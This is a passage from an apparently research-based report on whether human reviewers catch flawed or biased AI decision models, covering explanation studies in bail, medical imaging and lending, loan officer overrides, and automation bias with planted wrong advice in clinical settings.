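The model and its explanation agree in every case, although the model uses only the forbidden variable and the explanation mentions only the permitted one. Real variables are rarely identical, but an explanation can mislead whenever the permitted variables together can approximately predict the forbidden ones. This supports Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations.

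The researchers set out to mislead people, but a developer could produce the same effect without meaning to, for example by removing race from the explanation because the law forbids its use. People who saw the first explanation, which did mention race, rejected the model almost as often as people who saw the model itself. So a post-hoc explanation can expose a flaw, but only if whoever builds the explanation includes the flaw in it.

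The 9.1% is probably one student out of eleven, which would mean that ten of eleven rejected the flawed rules when they could read them. Data scientists caught the problems in faulty census data far less often. But the rules explicitly included race, and the students had recently helped decide that a bail model shouldn't use it. The 88% approval of the third explanation at least suggests that the students weren't rejecting everything.

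Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students question the model, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that reviewers should choose their own questions rather than depend on a summary the developer chose.

### Clinicians shown a biased model's heat maps

Some policies assume that clinicians will spot a model's errors if they can see its reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings,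 laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. The next six came with a model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diseases. For three of these patients the scores came from a standard model, and for the other three the researchers had biased the scores for one disease. The trial registration, which Syfrah reproduces, lists the three biases:

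- The model always rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older.
- It always rated heart failure as likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or higher.
- It always rated COPD as likely if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Each participant encountered only one of these biases and didn't know which predictions it affected. About half of the clinicians saw only the scores. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50.

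| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model thus hurt performance far more than the standard model helped it. Jabbour and colleagues estimate that heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This range is compatible with heat maps preventing more than half of the loss or making it slightly worse. Heat maps were also associated with a gain of about 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they worked specifically as a warning.

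The researchers had expected the flaw to be obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's maps concentrated entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example from a model that the team had trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. The heat map highlights bones, whose density falls with age, and leaves the lungs largely unmarked. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have.

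To catch the flaw from the heat map, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, notice that they were on the bones, and infer that the model was using age. A readable model would have contained a rule like "if age is 80 or over, pneumonia is likely", which a doctor can question directly. The filter was probably even harder to identify, since no single part of an X-ray corresponds to it.

These clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to approve the model. A reviewer with more time could compare the heat maps of twenty older patients with those of twenty younger ones, and might then notice the highlighted bones. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34), and someone with training in AI might have read the maps better. On the other hand, the biases were large and simple, and the researchers considered the maps obvious, whereas real flaws are often subtler. The models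 are old, but that alone doesn't make the experiment outdated, because it studied how clinicians respond to a known bias.

### Results that differ from person to person

Later experiments in medical imaging mostly found that a model's predictions help clinicians and that explanations add little. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

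Averages like these can hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Clinicians normally take measurements for this, so estimating by eye was unfamiliar. The participants worked alone first, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, with at least a day between stages.

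Ordinary heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. The researchers therefore used a model that compares parts of an image with parts of earlier ones. For example, it might estimate that a fetus is about 30 weeks old because it resembles another 30-week fetus. The explanation marked the matching areas and showed the earlier images beside the new one.

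The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days. With explanations, six people improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days.

Some participants found that the marked areas showed them where to look. Others were confused, and one reported that the boxes and heat maps "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another participant stopped looking at the model's predictions because of the explanations. People who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions about AI didn't predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used these traits to choose reviewers. However, the study had only ten participants, so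 it could have detected only strong predictors.

The participants became slightly more confident at each stage, but their trust in the model did not rise. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, participants did trust the model more when it came with explanations. Their average trust rating was 7.3 for the model without explanations, 8.4 for their own manual scoring and 8.8 for the model with explanations. One participant's trust appeared misplaced, because that person performed below par. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear and relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust and confusing ones can lower it.

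Trust and average accuracy are poor measures of whether an explanation exposes errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but the advice was correct in every case, so any explanation that persuaded people to agree would have looked helpful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, mentions a more informative study in which some of the advice was wrong. Explanations improved clinicians' combined score for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But such a score can rise because people accept more correct advice, even if they reject no more of the incorrect advice.

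### Reasons written in plain language

A language model can explain its advice in a paragraph, so the reader doesn't have to interpret a heat map. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, groups these written rationales with heat maps and importance lists, and stresses that an explanation must also be accurate. A fluent paragraph can mention all the factors a doctor approves of and omit the one that decided the case, as the third bail explanation did. Written reasons can easily sound like a colleague's, so they may be more persuasive than a heat map when they are wrong.

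Reviewers can test a stated reason by changing the facts. Suppose a model recommends against a blood thinner and lists the patient's recent fall as a reason. The reviewer can delete the fall from the record and run the model again. If the advice stays the same, the fall wasn't necessary for it, though another stated reason may have been sufficient. Repeating this for a hundred patients would show how often removing a stated reason changes the advice. It would not reveal the influence of a factor missing from the rationales, such as the day of admission, unless the reviewer thought to change that too.

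## Whether reviewers notice unfair or perverse logic in lending

Anyone can read all the points in a credit scorecard, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. Lenders also routinely check for perverse logic by seeing whether each variable's points move in the expected direction. This check finds variables whose points move the wrong way but can't find proxies, which people who work with credit models often miss too.

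### A direction check and what gets past it

To build a scorecard, a developer sorts past borrowers into bins, such as ranges of monthly income, and counts how many in each bin repaid and how many defaulted. Dividing the first number by the second gives the bin's odds of repayment. A common scale adds 20 points each time the odds double. If income were the only variable, a bin would earn

points = 20 × log₂(odds in the bin / odds among all borrowers)

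With several variables, a regression adjusts the points for the overlap between them. The table applies the formula to 10,000 invented borrowers.

| Monthly income | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | Points | Points with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | −22 | −22 |
| 2,000 to 3,999 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | +2 | +2 |
| 4,000 to 7,999 | 2,960 | 148 | 5% | +23 | +23 |
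| 8,000 or more | 40 | 4 | 10% | +2 | +23 |

An applicant who earns 9,000 gets 21 points fewer than one who earns 6,000, so a pay rise could get someone refused a loan. The score probably drops because the top income bin contains only 40 people. Even if their true default rate were 5%, there would be about a 14% chance of four or more of them defaulting.

A monotonicity constraint on income removes the reversal by merging the top two bins. The merged bin has 3,000 borrowers, of whom 152 defaulted (5.1%), and is worth 23 points. The other bins keep their points.

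Software can find every such reversal, but the reviewer still has to decide whether one might reflect a real pattern among borrowers. If people who exaggerate their income tend to claim more than 8,000, the top bin's default rate may be accurate, and the constraint would hide a useful warning.

Suppose the card also awards points for time at the current address. In this invented population, 16% of borrowers born abroad default, compared with 8% of other borrowers, and time at the address makes no difference to the default rate within either group.

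| Time at address | Share born abroad | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 50% | 12% |
| 2 to 5 years | 25% | 10% |
| Over 5 years | 5% | 8.4% |

The rate in the top row is 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 8% = 12%. Defaults fall steadily as time at the address rises, so the points move in the expected direction and a constraint would change nothing. But time at the address predicts repayment only because it is a proxy for place of birth. To discover this, the reviewer needs default rates broken down by both address and birthplace, and the lender may never have recorded birthplace. Reviewers may even accept the proxy more readily because it moves in the expected direction, since the neurologists who rated dementia rules preferred rules that did.

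### Explanations that exposed gender but not its proxy

In their guidance on model risk, bank supervisors expect lenders to review their models, but no study cited here tested whether credit officers would approve a whole scorecard that researchers knew was flawed. Most of the studies measure decisions about individual applicants, so they are only indirect evidence about model approval.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) also asked participants to judge the model. The 350 participants were US adults recruited online, not professional lenders. The researchers took about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a lending website, and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time. They trained some models that could use gender and others that used the borrower's university instead,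 which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

Each participant saw ten loan applicants with a model's predictions and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. Women's acceptance rate was therefore two-thirds of men's, below the four-fifths that US anti-discrimination law uses as a warning level. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the prediction. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders. The table shows the effect of adding the charts.

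| Effect of the charts | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The charts helped participants see that a model used gender, but not that university was a proxy for it. In both cases, participants who saw the charts accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions. One participant wrote of someone from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Participants still treated women more equally than the model did, but the charts reduced how much of its bias they corrected.

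Participants then learned that the model had failed the four-fifths test, and some of those who had seen universities also learned which colleges had mostly female students. With this information, participants who had the charts rated the proxy model 0.66 points less fair and accepted 10 percentage points more women in the next ten cases. Those without charts also rated the model less fair, but their ratio of women's to men's acceptances didn't change significantly. The information roughly undid the effect of the charts, so participants with both charts and full information were not significantly fairer than people who had received neither.

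The participants had a reason to follow the model, because gender predicted repayment in the altered data. The charts raised the expected accuracy of their judgments by about four percentage points for the model that used gender and two for the proxy model.

The experiment supports giving reviewers figures on how a variable relates to gender or race before asking for a verdict. One participant suspected, without being told, that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but couldn't tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. A credit officer might know more about borrowers, but wouldn't necessarily know the gender balance of every college.

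### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). In it, 1,411 people working in banking or human resources in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants. The 705 bankers chose whom to lend to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, turned it into 300, and decided how much to return. Each banker's pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

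About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The rest saw grades from one of two systems. The "fair" one used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" one also used gender and nationality and gave better grades to men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants also saw the weight and preferred value for each trait, so users of the generic system could see that it favored men and Germans.

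Participants followed the generic system as often as the fair one and, despite the warning, rated it no less fair. But they didn't follow either system closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to use algorithms, not automation bias, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the same experiment. The low adherence also limits what the comparison can show, because if users of the generic system had ignored its advice completely, their rate would have fallen by only about five percentage points.

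The generic system still shifted choices towards men and Germans. According to the conference paper, participants without AI favoured women, and the generic system turned this into a bias against women. The results chapter of the full report instead describes a smaller bias against men overall, with a bias against women only among male participants. In both accounts, the system increased discrimination against Italians.

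Many participants may not have considered the system's logic a flaw. When asked beforehand about their own preferences, only 17% rated an applicant's gender irrelevant, and only 10% rated nationality irrelevant. A reviewer who thinks a trait is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan won't object to a rule that uses it, however clearly the rule is displayed. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

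Bankers with the generic system would also have earned more by always following its recommendations, receiving an average of 120 units back from their chosen borrowers instead of 110. The fair system's recommendations would have returned 115. These figures may overstate both systems' performance, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test them on. Even so, participants could reasonably expect that ignoring gender and nationality would cost them money.

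Bonuses tied to repayment may also discourage people from looking for bias. Rand (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could see an explanation of why an AI system rated one borrower as riskier than another, and this might have revealed the influence of race or gender. Participants often skipped the explanation, especially when their bonus depended on repayment. A lender that rewards staff only for repayment may gain little by making explanations available.

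### Explanations that improved credit staff's decisions

*1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports more encouraging evidence from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Loan evaluators made more accurate decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both extensive information about applicants and explanations from the model. The combination prompted them to reconsider cases and notice relationships in the data that they had overlooked.

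*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examined when loan evaluators should depart from a model's advice. Lu describes the field experiment in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The model was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its errors. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation didn't disagree much more often than the others, but they were better at choosing when to disagree.

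The most useful clue was a recommendation that seemed to contradict its own reasons. As a hypothetical example, a model might advise refusing an applicant while listing mostly favourable factors. Evaluators who overrode such recommendations reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals that ended in default, but those who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

These evaluators were experienced and assessed real applicants, unlike the online participants in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. They may also have been looking for a different kind of error. An inconsistent explanation is a sign that the model may have misjudged an applicant, but a proxy can produce a consistent explanation for every applicant, as time at an address would on the invented scorecard. Better overrides in individual cases therefore don't show that the same staff would find a proxy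 if they reviewed the scorecard.

### When loan officers' overrides add information

A loan officer may know something missing from the model's data, such as that a customer has just won a large contract. But the officer may also be tired, under pressure to meet a target, or friendly with the applicant. Field studies have found both useful and harmful overrides.

For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, which provides AI-generated credit scores to firms that sell goods on credit (Costello is on its advisory board). They randomly gave half of 428 such lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line, and told them to use their "expertise and private information". The other lenders could still depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

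Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, so their total lending stayed about the same. On average, their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or private firms with social media accounts.

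Credit risk got worse, however, among customers that several lenders were competing for. The lenders with the slider also won more future orders from these customers, so they may have accepted the extra risk on purpose. An override that looks like an error in predicting default can be a deliberate business decision, so overrides are weaker evidence that a model is wrong.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers did better in 52% of cases,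 but on average they earned less than the AI would have, by about 0.5% of the loan amount.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these approved loans, but the officers hadn't necessarily found errors in most of them. The company had brought loan officers back because a legal cap on interest rates had led its AI to reject too many applicants for the business to grow. The study also covers only approved loans, so it can't measure how often officers wrongly refused applicants whom the AI would have accepted.

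The officers added more value when their notes recorded information such as the state of the borrower's supply chain, likely support from family or the reasons for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours, in the half hour before dinner, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned officers to applicants or times of day.

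Complex applications were a particular problem, such as those from borrowers who had loans from other institutions or worked in an industry the officer didn't know. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found something similar in a randomised experiment on car loans. Algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human decisions. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but human performance fell sharply on complex and risky ones.

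This is compatible with the finding that discretion helped lenders with obscure firms. An obscure firm is hard for a model to assess because relevant facts are missing from its data, and a lender who knows the firm can supply them. A complex application may contain plenty of data, which a program can combine more reliably than a tired loan officer. Overrides are therefore most promising when the officer can name a relevant fact that the model didn't have.

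In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly including the default rate of an officer's past loans in performance reviews. After that, the officers' private information added more value and personal connections did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm. Chen, Cheng and colleagues think the new policy made the work more mentally demanding. So better incentives can make people more careful without giving them more capacity to check.

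Lenders could also use overrides to review the scorecard itself. If officers often raise the credit limits of applicants in one income bin, and those applicants repay, the scorecard probably gives that bin too few points. The developer would need the repayment records as well as the overrides, because officers could just as easily be raising limits to meet Friday targets or because of personal connections. Even then, the lender could detect a proxy from the log only if it could compare outcomes across the affected groups.

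## Whether unsafe machine advice is caught at the point of use

A hospital may accept a hurried review of a decision rule because doctors can still overrule its advice when they use it. This safeguard works only if doctors reject harmful advice without also rejecting much of the good advice. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they followed it.

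### How people come to rely on a machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by giving a dose that a program has set too high. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes evidence of both from aviation and monitoring tasks, and says the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. At that rate, a doctor who would make 20 errors in 100 cases when working alone would make about 25 when given wrong advice.

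People may miss unsafe advice because checking it takes effort or because other tasks compete for their attention. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to a program as its output becomes harder to verify. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both experts and novices monitor a machine less carefully when manual tasks compete for their attention.

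Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes unsafe advice harder to catch. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. It was not more frequent under time pressure, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. But participants under time pressure did move closer to the wrong advice, which could make their errors more serious.

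People may also check less if they think someone else is responsible for the result. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were made responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Finally, people learn to trust a machine that has usually been right. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites research in which people became less likely to question automation once they perceived it as reliable at least 70% of the time. This trust can be reasonable. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

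(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%

The model is wrong in 17% of disagreements, so a doctor who always defers to it will be right more often than one who never does, but will catch none of its errors. To catch them, the doctor must recognise which disagreements the model has got wrong.

### Mammograms and the value of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

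| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. The gap also varies between tasks. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

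A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among the most experienced it stayed at 19.

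Practice at the particular task seems to protect people from bad advice. Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which doctors received wrong advice about chest X-rays. The advice influenced all of them, but it had more effect on internal and emergency medicine doctors, who had less expertise in the task. They were susceptible whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a person, so some of what looks like automation bias may be deference to any adviser. A senior physician who knows a disease well may have had little practice at reviewing decision rules, so seniority alone is a poor basis for choosing a reviewer.

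### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Experience protected doctors less when they had no agreed answer to compare the advice with. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Depending on the case, they had no extra information, saw what other doctors had prescribed, or saw doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a treatment policy learned from hospital records. Some of the AI's suggestions came with a list of the variables that had influenced them.

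The AI's advice shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour without the list and by 85 with it. Neither the doctors' years of experience nor their attitude to AI was strongly related to how closely they followed the advice. Because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, the experiment could show that the advice influenced doctors but not whether it misled them.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses, saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI, and could then revise their choice. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out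 automatically. Two of the six recommendations were for doses that most specialists would consider dangerous, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (their hit rate) and 29% of the safe ones (their false alarm rate). If 10 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors with these rates would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 26 safe ones, and 2.6% of the recommendations they let through would be unsafe.

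Festor and colleagues also give a higher figure, 92%, which includes doctors who let the unsafe advice stand but asked for a senior opinion. The 29% for safe advice doesn't include such requests, so the two figures aren't comparable. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 36% of the cases with safe advice and in 40% of all cases before they saw any advice.

Junior and senior doctors didn't differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice, but juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%). A hospital without a senior doctor available at night would lose much of the protection these second opinions provide. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. This persuaded two doctors, both junior, to let through an unsafe recommendation they had meant to stop.

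Nineteen of the doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They looked mostly at the recommendation. The screen also offered four kinds of explanation, including predicted mortality and similar past cases. The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether this difference was real. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors didn't look significantly more at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They may have recognised the dose as dangerous from what they already knew, without finding out why the AI had recommended it.

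The test conditions made errors easier to catch than usual. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The doctors weren't under time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. Subtler errors seem harder to catch. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Clinicians also did badly with the biased diagnostic models described earlier. But these studies differ in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the size of the error.

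### Convincing answers from language models

A wrong dose may stand out as a number, but a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

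Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often (76.1% against 90.5%). These averages cover all six cases, but only three had altered recommendations. If the three unaltered recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the altered cases must have been about twice as large, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read its errors was probably even larger.

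The course therefore didn't fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so, like the mammography experiment, it compares the effects of right and wrong advice.

Source citations can make wrong advice harder to reject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and they could change their own answer.

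Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA disagreed. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

Looking for a supporting citation was still a sensible test, though it failed on a minority of answers. In a subset of questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. The comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused them to switch, since a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it. But a decision rule can create the same problem if its developer presents it with references to the medical literature. A reviewer could confirm that low potassium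 is dangerous, as the cited paper says, and still miss that the rule endangers patients with failing kidneys.

### Errors that researchers didn't plant

Errors planted in machine advice often concern cases that doctors would otherwise get right, whereas real models may fail on cases that are hard for everyone. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the model was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). The pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 93 of the 120, but in 81 of those the diagnosis without AI was also wrong. Only 12 correct diagnoses became incorrect in this way, while 477 incorrect ones became correct.

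Automation bias therefore did little harm in this trial compared with the model's benefits. But the pathologists were a poor safeguard against the model's mistakes, which they avoided in at most 27 of 120 cases (23%). A hospital can't count on its doctors to catch a model's errors in cases that the doctors themselves find difficult.

Doctors do better when they can check the machine's output against evidence they know how to read. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected the label in three quarters of cases, but 10% of the errors led to unnecessary drugs.

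### Warnings and training

A general warning may change how readily people object to advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. It may not even affect how readily they object, since the bankers who were warned about their grading system followed it as often as others followed the fair system.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes one of the more encouraging experiments. In it, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified pictures of tissue with help from a biased AI. The researchers told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no information. The paper concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt an AI's bias. However, the pictures were simple mixtures of dark and light cells, so students could see the answer by looking carefully, whereas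 a doctor who receives the same warning about a sepsis dose cannot check the dose so easily.

In the flight simulations cited in *Check the box!*, people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who weren't. Crews working together were as susceptible to the bias as people working alone. A second signature on an approval form may therefore achieve little if both reviewers see the same recommendation and neither has to check it independently.

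### Good advice that doctors ignore

People can also rely on a machine too little. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, and others whose trust collapsed after they saw an error, even when the system was performing as well as expected.

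In the dermatology experiment, CORA was right in 171 cases where the physician's first answer was wrong, and the physicians failed to correct their answer in 61 of them. The opposite failure, giving up a right answer when CORA was wrong, occurred in only 17 cases. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had accepted all of its answers, but they would have caught none of its errors.

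An earlier randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant benefit from giving physicians access to a language model. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. The physicians may have ignored good suggestions or failed to ask the model the right questions. According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better.

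Telling staff to be more sceptical therefore has a drawback, because they may also reject more good advice. In the simulated ward, doctors already stopped 29% of safe recommendations, although stopping one did less harm if their own dose was equally good. If a model is usually right, a small increase in rejections of good advice can outweigh a large improvement in catching its rare errors. For example, if 98 of 100 recommendations are correct, rejecting another 5% of the correct ones to catch one more error means losing about five good recommendations. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would have done.

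### From single recommendations to rules

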